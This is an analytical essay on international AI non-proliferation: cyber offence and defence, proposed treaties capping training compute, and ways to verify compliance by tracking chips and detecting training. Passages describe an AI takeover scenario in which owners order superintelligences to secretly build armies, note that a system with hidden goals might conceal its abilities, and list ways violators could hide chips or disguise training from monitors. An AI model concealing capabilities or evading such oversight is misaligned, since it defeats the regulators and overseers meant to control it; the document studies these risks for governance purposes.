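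Neither proposal is presented as a defence against a hostile superintelligence. Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover, and she is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that non-proliferation would be appealing, and possibly even necessary, if future AI were a superintelligence, but they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They also expect good cybersecurity to help against misaligned AI, which is plausible for systems not far beyond human ability. Their case is much stronger against criminals with AI tools than against the worst system that premise 4 covers.

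The two worldviews also sometimes recommend opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models because they let more people defend themselves, but concede that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would cautiously promote open models for now and prepare to change course. But a published model can't be withdrawn, so governments might only be able to change the policy for later models.

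### The balance between attack and defence

Resilience is easier when defence is cheap. The offence–defence balance describes how much it costs to attack compared with how much it costs to defend, and it differs between fields. In cybersecurity, attackers have the advantage that they need only one serious flaw while defenders have to find and repair them all. If defenders repair each of n flaws with probability q, independently, the chance that at least one remains is:

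P = 1 − q<sup>n</sup>

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), AI in a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 61 per cent. At that repair rate, a program with ten flaws would have a 99 per cent chance of still having at least one.

Defenders also have an advantage. The same report notes that an attack usually takes several steps, and defenders may notice it at any of them. If an attack has ten steps and defenders have a 20 per cent chance of catching each one, only about 11 per cent of attacks succeed. But an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Cheap AI helps attackers by letting them keep trying.

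Measurements of the balance between attack and defence differ, partly because they cover different kinds of attack. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* cites research on attackers who send software projects a repair that secretly contains a new flaw. Such an attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated checks catch only about 62 per cent of cases. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in live contests where they attacked opponents' systems and protected their own. When defenders had to keep their services running as well as secure, the difference between attack and defence was not statistically significant. This suggests that attackers do not always win, although a contest gives both sides the same resources and a hospital may have far fewer than its attackers.

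The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers can use unreliable tools, while a power company cannot risk using a security program that might shut down the grid. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) summarises the position of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders will succeed if they adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers. The balance between attack and defence therefore depends on institutions as well as technology.

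Events in 2026 tested whether defence could replace non-proliferation. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Within about a month they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, and knew of repairs to only 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

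Anthropic estimated that its model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source projects. Maintainers would have to fix about 560 a month to repair them all within seven months, AISI's longest estimate of the lag. Anthropic expected the pace to improve, because most maintainers had only recently received their reports and some had probably made repairs without announcing them. Organisations that repair their own code were much quicker. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and companies used another Anthropic model to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

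A message on the mailing list of the computer security project Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures of 1,596 open-source flaws reported and 97 repaired, across all severities. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of repairs strange and criticised the company for asking people to trust data that it would not release. Anthropic also benefits when people believe its models are unusually powerful, but it would have little reason to invent slow repairs.

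A more public test came in October, with two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The flaws were more than ten years old, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Researchers had noticed bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team using AI worked out how to exploit them and told the foundation that maintains PHP. The plan was to distribute the fix before announcing the flaws, but *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the secrecy broke down more than six hours early. A second team had learned that something was wrong with PHP and independently found the same problem that night. Governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 21 October (Scribner, 2026, *Black October*).

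Whittaker concludes that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacking. They succeeded because researchers who meant no harm found the flaws first and kept them secret while others prepared a fix. A second team quickly found the flaws too, which shows how little time defenders may have to fix them once people know where to look.

By then, attackers also had a powerful model that nobody could take away from them. Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had matched Mythos. In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. More than a month after GLM-5.3 came out, Lambert saw little public evidence of one, and argued that open models speed up existing trouble without creating an entirely new level of risk. But hackers had just been suspected of stealing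 billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, emergency security teams were overstretched, and Lambert was nervous about the prediction. A few months without a catastrophe is good evidence against the most extreme forecasts, but weaker evidence about stronger models. Defenders may also have fared well partly because Anthropic had withheld Mythos while they prepared.

A software company can fix a flaw on millions of computers in a day, but nobody can repair the human body that way. A disease that began with 100 people and doubled every week would infect 6.7 billion people in 26 weeks if nothing slowed it. Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first approval of a fully tested vaccine, and most people waited longer for a dose. Defences against a fast-moving disease therefore have to be ready before it appears.

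On the other hand, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker must obtain materials, gain access to specialised equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, which would help whether or not the customer had used AI. Attempts are also likely to be much rarer than cyberattacks, though a single success could be catastrophic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not expect attacks as soon as they become widely possible, but sees a serious risk over several years of one with casualties "potentially in the millions or more".

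Toner judged in 2025 that the adaptation buffer had already begun for models that can help a beginner make a known pathogen. Governments have made limited use of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, and blame a political system in which too many people can block action. They think the government should improve its ordinary policymaking instead of turning to emergency powers. Their diagnosis is fair, but it weakens their case. They compare non-proliferation as governments would actually enforce it with a level of resilience that governments have so far failed to provide.

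### Many obedient superintelligences

Even developers who solve alignment might want non-proliferation. The LessWrong post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which people learn to build AIs that reliably follow their owners' orders and can improve their own intelligence. Unless someone carries out a pivotal act, more and more people acquire such AIs. Sooner or later, an owner orders an AI to hide, improve itself, secretly build an army of robots and take over.

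The post compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once, since whoever attacks first probably wins. Peaceful owners may have to attack because they fear somebody else will. The owners most willing to kill many people are also the most likely to attack first, so the worst of them may end up in control. Good security helps little if an attacker can avoid everybody's networks and prepare underground or in space.

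The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking in a given year, independently of the others, nine owners face a 36 per cent chance of at least one attack within 50 years. With 1,000 owners, the chance is 63 per cent in the first year alone. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, which the post cites as a partly encouraging precedent. It concludes that a handful of governments with superintelligences might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely.

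One commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* objected that the post contradicts itself by assuming that a pivotal act would be difficult but that the first attacker would win. An attack that defeats everyone and stops them from building new AIs is a pivotal act, so if the first attacker would win, pivotal acts can't be so difficult. The author replied that a pivotal act can succeed and still be bloody and dangerous, so decent people would hesitate to attempt one even though ruthless people might not.

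This answer removes the contradiction, but the danger still depends on attackers having a decisive advantage. If many defenders with equally good AIs could detect secret factories, or survive a first strike and retaliate, attacking would be much less attractive. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would favour attack. Today's cyberattacks are poor evidence, because their victims usually recover and get another chance to defend themselves.

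The post's author hopes that the first people to control such AIs will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with their own AIs and share the benefits. This would be non-proliferation in the strict sense, since those people would keep the AIs they denied to others. Fewer people could start a war, but a few would have the means to create the kind of permanent dictatorship that Bengio fears. Everyone else would have to trust the owners to share the benefits, and could do little if they didn't.

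## What an agreement would have to forbid and allow

An agreement that bans unconstrained AI but allows limited AI has to define the difference in a way officials can apply before anyone finishes building a dangerous system. Most proposals set a limit on the amount of computing. Officials can measure that, but many limited designs are safe because they lack goals or autonomy, and a computing limit doesn't distinguish them from systems that have both.

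### The limits in the MIRI draft

The fullest draft is the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, and the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. These are its main rules:

| Activity | Status |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Illegal |
| Training a new model with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Legal if American and Chinese inspectors approve, and only with listed methods |
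| Training a new model with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Legal without approval |
| Giving an existing model more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training | Illegal |
| Keeping a cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site | Illegal |
| Running existing models | Legal |
| Research into stronger general AI, better AI chips or training across scattered sites | Illegal or monitored, depending on the topic |
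| Research into particular uses, such as drug discovery | Legal if it does not advance general abilities |

The ban on training sets a low compute limit. DeepSeek had already used three times the limit to train its V3 model, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. The earlier example of a run on 100,000 chips for 100 days would use about 350 times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same compute. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

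The limit of 16 chips is meant to make illegal training impractically slow. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in FP16, a standard number format. If n chips run at half of full speed, a training run of C FLOP takes:

t = C / (n × 0.5 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>) seconds

Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about four years to reach the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues give about one week and two years, because they assume a less precise number format in which the chips work twice as fast.

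Eight such owners who pooled their chips over the internet could, in principle, reach the ban's threshold in six months. The draft closes this loophole on paper by counting chips as one cluster if their owners network them to work together, and by restricting research into training across scattered sites. The compute needed for a given capability also keeps falling, so the draft restricts research into better algorithms to keep 16 chips from becoming enough to train something dangerous.

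The coalition's technical body could allow training above the limit for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and anything else its director judged safe, though the United States or China could veto any exemption. The director could also tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

### Caps, liability and licences

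Aguirre would put the numerical limits much higher and rely more on ordinary law. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* sets out four measures for closing the gates to AGI and superintelligence:

1. Compute accounting: developers report the compute they use to train and run any model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP a second.
2. Caps: nobody may put more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP into a model, or run one faster than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP a second.
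3. Liability: developers and hosts of AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable are responsible for any harm it does, even if they were careful.
4. Tiered rules: the requirements for a licence become stricter as a system becomes more capable. At the lowest level, developers only notify the authorities. At the highest, they must give numerical guarantees of safety before they build anything.

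Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times the MIRI limit, and no developer had reached it when he proposed it. His speed cap is roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. The MIRI draft has no fixed speed limit, although its technical body could impose one on particular sites. A speed limit addresses the danger, which a training limit misses, that a model of modest ability might do a great deal of research if its owner ran enough copies.

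The compute caps are meant to prevent runaway superintelligence. Aguirre accepts that they are probably too high to prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt civilisation. He also calls compute a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk". Liability and licences would therefore have to prevent AGI. A developer could escape the heaviest liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive (largely unable to act by itself). In some cases, executives would be personally and even criminally liable. Aguirre expects that most companies would then put off building full AGI until they could make it trustworthy.

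Governments could introduce liability faster than licences. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law, whereas courts already hold developers responsible for some harms, and a short statute could clarify the rest. But nobody could sue a company that had caused human extinction, and a company that expects superintelligence to make it all-powerful may not fear a lawsuit. Liability would also do little to restrain a secret military project. Aguirre's proposal partly addresses these problems by letting judges order a halt before any harm occurs and by keeping the caps in case liability fails.

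### One project for the whole world

Other proposals would give the most advanced work to a single international organisation. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes one secure facility where leading experts would develop powerful AI safely. Training above a set amount of compute would be illegal everywhere else. In *Taking control* (2023), the consortium would also share the benefits of safe systems worldwide and help prevent illegal development.

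This arrangement simplifies the legal line because the law only has to settle who may train a large model, and the project decides how to design it. A group such as LawZero could build a large question-answerer, but only inside the project. Having one developer also reduces the total risk. In the earlier example, five developers with separate 10 per cent risks had a combined risk of 41 per cent, so a single project could be twice as risky as any one of them and still cut the total by about half. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that securing one project may be more efficient than securing many if each extra developer brings large risks of its own.

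The idea resembles a 1946 American plan for nuclear technology, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) discuss in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. The report concluded that inspecting rival national programmes could never provide security, and recommended an international monopoly instead. Governments did not adopt the plan. Emery-Xu and his colleagues think a monopoly on AI would need less intrusive monitoring than limits on many national programmes, but might weaken national sovereignty.

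A successful project could become more powerful than any of its founding states. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most states would therefore be unlikely to want one. Scher and colleagues treat a cautious, globally monitored project as a possible condition for ending the halt, so they would postpone this problem until alignment research was much further along. That order seems safer, since researchers with a monopoly would still need to learn how to control what they build.

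### Telling limited systems from unconstrained ones

The weakness of a compute limit is clearest when it is applied to particular systems. Here is how the MIRI draft and Aguirre's measures would probably treat four of them:

| System | MIRI draft | Aguirre's measures |
|---|---|---|
| A program that only reads X-rays, trained with 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | Legal without approval | Legal, with ordinary liability |
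| A general question-answerer with no goals, trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Illegal unless exempted | Legal with a licence, and with lower liability if the developer can show that it is passive |
| An agent that somebody makes by adding a loop to an existing open-weight model | Legal | Strictest licence, and strict liability for the model's developer or host, if it is capable enough |
| An autonomous general agent, trained with 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | Illegal | Illegal |

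The MIRI draft would forbid the large question-answerer but allow the agent, because it restricts training, and adding a loop to a model requires no training. A developer who exceeded the training limit without permission would also be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, even if the model had no goals.

The draft could particularly hinder work on Scientist AI. If the design is as capable as Bengio expects, research on it might count as improving general AI, which the draft restricts. The coalition would also have to approve LawZero's new training method before any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. It could exempt the work as safety research, but the United States or China could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

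Scher and colleagues can reasonably defend forbidding scale first and making exceptions later. They want to prevent superintelligence, and an agent built from an existing model is about as intelligent as that model. A much larger question-answerer might be superhuman, and somebody could then add the loop that makes it an agent. But this defence works only if existing models are not already dangerous as agents. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not, and warned that a later agreement would also have to control how people run models, which is harder to monitor than training.

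A better test might be based on how a developer trains a system. For runs between the two thresholds, the MIRI draft already requires developers to show inspectors all their code and data. Inspectors could check whether the training rewards a model for its effects on the world, which training must never do under LawZero's safety case. This would distinguish a question-answerer from an agent better than compute does. But a developer could pass the inspection and then add a short period of training that did reward such effects. Inspectors also cannot read a finished model's goals from its parameters.

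Testing what a system can do would avoid some of these problems. Finke suggests that an agreement might forbid AI that can copy itself without help, do a large share of today's intellectual work autonomously, or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. A question-answering system that could do none of this by itself would remain legal, however large it was. But officials would have to run the tests after training, when a dangerous system might already exist. Developers would have an incentive to make their system look weaker than it was, and a system with hidden goals might also conceal its abilities. Finke adds that nobody has defined these capability levels in a way that would withstand deliberate evasion, and that states may disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to forbid.

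Aguirre would instead make developers prove that their systems are limited. His detailed liability rules treat a system as passive only if it can do very little by itself "even under modest modification". The condition is sensible, but a general question-answerer would probably fail it, because running it in a loop is a modest modification. Elsewhere in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre counts such systems as tools, though he admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily make autonomous.

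Narrow systems are much easier to recognise. An official can establish that a program reads X-rays and does nothing else, and running it in a loop would not change that. Limits on capability are also fairly easy to apply, because small training runs generally produce weaker models. An agreement could therefore allow these two kinds of limited AI under simple rules. A powerful general AI that is safe only because it lacks goals or means of acting would need individual approval and continued supervision.

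### When others can convert a limited model

The supervision would have to cover the model's weights, because whoever obtains them may be able to remove the limit. How much an agreement could do to prevent this depends on how much training it takes to turn the model into a good agent. Suppose a laboratory trains a question-answerer with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a thief copies it. If the extra training takes 1 per cent as much compute, the thief would need four years on 16 hidden chips. If it takes 0.01 per cent, the thief would need two weeks. If running the model in a loop is enough, the thief would need no extra training.

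The thief would still have to run the model. The MIRI draft limits an unmonitored cluster to the memory of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3 needs about 2,800 gigabytes, so it would not fit. The limit gives some protection against the largest models, but none against a smaller model trained to imitate one of them.

A powerful limited model is therefore itself a proliferation risk. *Keep the Future Human* recommends that regulators assume even closed models will spread unless their security is very good. Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models from safety rules. He also warns against building a system before deciding whether it is too dangerous, since its owners will want to recover the cost and others will want to steal it.

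Nuclear energy poses a similar problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it further for bombs, so inspectors monitor civilian plants even if they have never been used to make weapons. An agreement could treat large question-answerers similarly, by keeping their weights at a few guarded sites and letting people send questions over the internet. Users would get most of the benefits, but whoever controlled the sites could see their questions and cut off their access.

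### The nuclear bargain

Countries that agree not to build the most powerful AI will want something in return. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire them. In exchange, they receive help with peaceful nuclear energy. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament and not to help others get the weapons.

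Emery-Xu and his colleagues use this bargain as a model for AI. In their version, which they call "NPT+", a few states keep the technology and prevent its spread, agree on rules for using it, and compensate everyone else. Limited AI could provide much of that compensation, roughly as nuclear power stations do in the nuclear bargain. Countries that gave up unconstrained AI would still get help from it with medicine, farming and science.

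For the compensation to work, people must be able to benefit from AI without possessing the dangerous version. Access over the internet could make this possible. But *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) doubts that sharing access to AI would help poorer communities as much as other kinds of development aid, because those communities face significant obstacles to benefiting from it. For example, a hospital without reliable electricity may need a generator more than it needs access to AI.

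Even generous compensation would leave a divide. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that their plan would strengthen the advantage of great powers over small ones, and think this is probably unavoidable while only some states hold the technology. Such a divide can last for decades. The nuclear treaty still recognises the same five nuclear powers after more than fifty years. Frustration with slow disarmament helped produce a second treaty, which bans nuclear weapons altogether. According to Finke, it has 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons.

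A strict copy of the nuclear bargain would also fail to prevent the catastrophe described in the argument about other developers, because those that already have advanced AI could keep building stronger systems. Emery-Xu and his colleagues think non-proliferation works best when the incentive to take risks levels off. A country that can already retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from another warhead, but a country with advanced AI may gain a lot from better AI. They conclude that non-proliferation alone is not enough if that incentive persists.

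Scher and colleagues borrow much of the nuclear treaty's structure but make the main prohibition apply to everybody. Neither the United States nor China could build superintelligence, so no country would have the special status that the treaty gives nuclear powers. They also set a much higher standard of success, because they consider it unacceptable for even one country to break through the ban. The nuclear treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, even though India, Israel and Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left it and then tested one.

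The draft agreement is less equal in other ways. The United States and China would be the only initial members of its governing council. Other countries could propose amendments, but the council could ignore them and adopt its own without those countries' consent. Members could buy AI chips under supervision, but would need the council's unanimous approval to buy the machines that make them. The council could also limit how many chips the world produced. Countries with few chips today might therefore never catch up.

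Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects who has the power to make an agreement work, and that a smaller group can change the rules quickly. The council could also admit more members. The point about speed is fair, but it does not answer the objection that Washington and Beijing would decide other countries' research policy. Their governments might still accept, since they currently have no vote on what American and Chinese laboratories build and would suffer from any catastrophe those laboratories caused.

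### Surveillance and abuse of power

The powers used to stop a dangerous laboratory could also help a government control its citizens. Under the MIRI draft, governments would track chips, monitor some researchers' jobs and punish forbidden research. Members could not teach, publish or fund prohibited work. A government could use these powers against a critic by classifying the critic's research as dangerous, and outsiders might be unable to check that claim if the details were secret.

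Scher and colleagues admit that people could abuse parts of the agreement, but think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give the public time to create institutions that could restrain such people. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some nuclear research. They also argue that narrow legal powers, multilateral control and openness could reduce abuse.

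The comparison is persuasive for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but people who think it is impossible or a century away would see the halt as creating new surveillance powers while preventing very little. Governments have abused similar powers they already hold, so the existence of those powers offers little reassurance. The proposed safeguards would depend on the two council members, and China's government already restricts political speech heavily.

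Aguirre's scheme would be less intrusive. He argues that a few large companies control the supply of advanced chips, so governments could enforce the caps mainly through those companies. The chips could report how much computing they did without revealing the data or the model. Its higher limits would also affect far fewer people than a rule about clusters of 17 chips. Aguirre accepts that the scheme would still look "a lot like a nationalization of computation" within each country, but he prefers this to a merger between governments and the leading AI companies, which would give governments the most powerful AI itself.

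Restricting research also raises concerns about free expression. Scher and colleagues cite a 1946 American law that made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government. They acknowledge that the law's constitutionality remains unresolved. They also note that the United States treated some encryption software as a military export until 1996. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping, so this example also shows how controls on research can obstruct something the public later needs.

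### How long the halt would last

The longer an agreement lasts, the more people miss out on the benefits that better AI would have provided. The MIRI draft would let people keep existing models and use new narrow systems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would still lose some benefits, but argue that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction far exceeds the risks societies accept elsewhere.

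Carlsmith's rough measure is that a year of delay has to remove between 0.1 and 1 percentage point of risk to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight one gives future generations. A halt that completely removed a 10-point risk would therefore justify up to about 10 years of delay for someone who gives them little weight, and about 100 years for someone who gives them a great deal. A halt that removed only half the risk would justify half as long. Anyone who expects fewer benefits from safe superintelligence than Carlsmith assumes should accept a longer delay.

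Scher and colleagues set no end date. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but alignment could take decades, and governments can always end a long halt early. They suggest that governments lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years, experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls exist against misuse and proliferation. Their other suggested condition is the globally monitored project. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power.

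These conditions would be hard to judge. Finke points out that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the wording of any condition, whether or not AI had become safe. Opponents of AI might try just as hard to keep the restrictions. If the condition were several years without an AI accident, for instance, somebody could cause an accident to prolong the halt. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled, so drafters would have no model to copy.

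Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave with four months' notice, because a frontier data centre can take as little as four months to build and members might need to respond to a country outside the agreement. The MIRI draft would require a year's notice and make a departing state surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

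The two plans also differ in what happens when governments disagree. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to relax them. Under Finke's plan, a refusal to extend the agreement could end the limits before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely.

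## How compliance could be checked

Governments are unlikely to respect limits on AI for long if they can't tell whether their rivals respect them too. To check, inspectors have to find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory, establish what the chips are doing, and detect forbidden research that needs very few chips. They need to do all four well because a violator can choose where to cheat. If inspectors would catch nine in ten violators who misuse declared chips but only four in ten who use undeclared chips, a sensible violator would choose the latter, and better monitoring of declared chips would not help.

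Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, catalogued methods for finding chips and checking their use, assuming that the violator is a state with plenty of money and skill. They concluded that most of the methods needed years of research, but that physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, argued that checks on data centres were possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

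### Finding existing chips

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because chips come from a few manufacturers, whereas a secret data centre may be hard to recognise and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. In the simplest version, each country declares its chips. International inspectors then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This needs no new technology, so inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in.

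The count covers only the chips that owners declare, and a small error could matter. If owners hid 1 per cent of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026, or about 9,000 chips, and ran them at half speed, they would exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about three days, but would need about three years to match 100,000 H100-class chips running for 100 days. An accurate count is therefore much better at preventing a secret frontier project than at preventing every violation.

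Inspectors also have to check that the chips they count are real. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works, look for altered labels and confirm the identity of everyone who shows them around.

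A search for undeclared sites would depend on indirect signs, such as power use and heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. With as much computing per megawatt as Huawei's Horinger data centre, a 10-megawatt site would support about 4,800 H100-equivalents and a 0.1-megawatt site about 48. Smaller data centres are also hard to tell apart from large hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, which use power around the clock.

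Infrared cameras can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that inspectors cannot tell from power use alone whether a site is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Intercepting internet traffic would not reliably help, because most of the distinctive traffic in a training run stays inside the site. Intelligence agencies might still find a very large secret data centre, but they could not rule out small ones.

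### Following new chips

New chips are easier to track, because only a handful of companies, such as TSMC, Intel, Samsung and SMIC, make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record the chips as they leave the factory and then check where they go. Avellar and Grunewald rated several ways of checking the location of exported chips, all of which they think the United States could introduce within about a year:

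| Method | How it works | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Auditors trace a sample of chips through sales and shipping records | Low | Low | Fairly established |
| On-site inspections | Inspectors visit and compare serial numbers with their records | High | High | Established |
| Video inspections | Inspectors view the data centre remotely | Medium | Moderate | Fairly established |
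| Random return requests | Owners must send back particular chips at short notice | High | Moderate | New |
| Delay-based checks | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | High | Low | New |

Delay-based checks work because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity cryptographically. If the reply arrives after t seconds, the distance d between them is limited by:

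d ≤ ct / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A chip that replies within 2 milliseconds is therefore at most 300 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because network delays can also slow replies from nearby chips.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location verification with Nvidia's H100 chips. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 servers could verify chip locations worldwide with good accuracy, and Nvidia could add the feature to existing chips with a software update.

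The chip industry has been less confident in public. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in a proposed American law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, one of its members, had privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia never put this in writing.

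On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Four days after Nvidia's announcement, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

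Location checks have several gaps. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always from Singapore, which lies across a narrow strait. The checks also can't show who is using a chip over the internet. Nvidia's tool relies on a feature that only its two newest chip families support, and Nvidia has not announced when the new requirement will start.

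Another weakness is that somebody with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the secret key it uses to prove its identity. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by tiny physical differences instead. Their prototype identified up to 100 per cent of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

These measures would enforce American export rules, but an international agreement would need more. China would want the same checks on chips inside the United States, and the United States would want them on Huawei's chips. Each government would also have to trust the servers and software that run the checks, and it probably would not if the other country's largest chip company operated them.

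### Establishing what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they would have to determine whether the chips are being used for training that the MIRI draft forbids or for inference (running a finished model), which it allows. Three teams tested ways of doing this in 2026.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a program to recognise when a GPU is being used to train an AI model. The program uses nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report every second, including temperature, power and memory use, none of which reveal the model or its data. They collected these measurements from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Over five rounds, they invented new ways of disguising training and then improved the program to catch them.

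In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead clamped a sensor around one chip's power cable. Kimpson trained the monitoring program only on permitted activities, and it raised an alarm at anything else. Scher and Thiergart had suggested this approach, which does not require inspectors to anticipate every way of disguising a forbidden activity.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, considered using a meter on a whole data centre's power supply to detect training. Large training runs alternate, typically about once a second, between calculation, when the chips use a lot of power, and communication, when they use less. This gives the power use a rhythm that inference lacks. Kimpson and colleagues tested their detector on simulated data centres.

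| Test | Training detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: measurements reported by the chip | 98.9 per cent of ordinary runs; 43 to 87 per cent accuracy on the hardest disguises | 3.06 per cent |
| Kimpson: current in one chip's cable | All 188 episodes hidden among permitted work, usually within seconds | One in 8.8 hours of permitted work |
| Kimpson and colleagues: simulated power of a data centre | At least 96 per cent of undisguised runs | 1 per cent |

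The results are encouraging but come from favourable conditions. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, whereas the largest current models have trillions. At one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,000 alarms an hour. This estimate is very rough, because it rests on a single alarm and the chip was idle for most of the time counted as permitted work.

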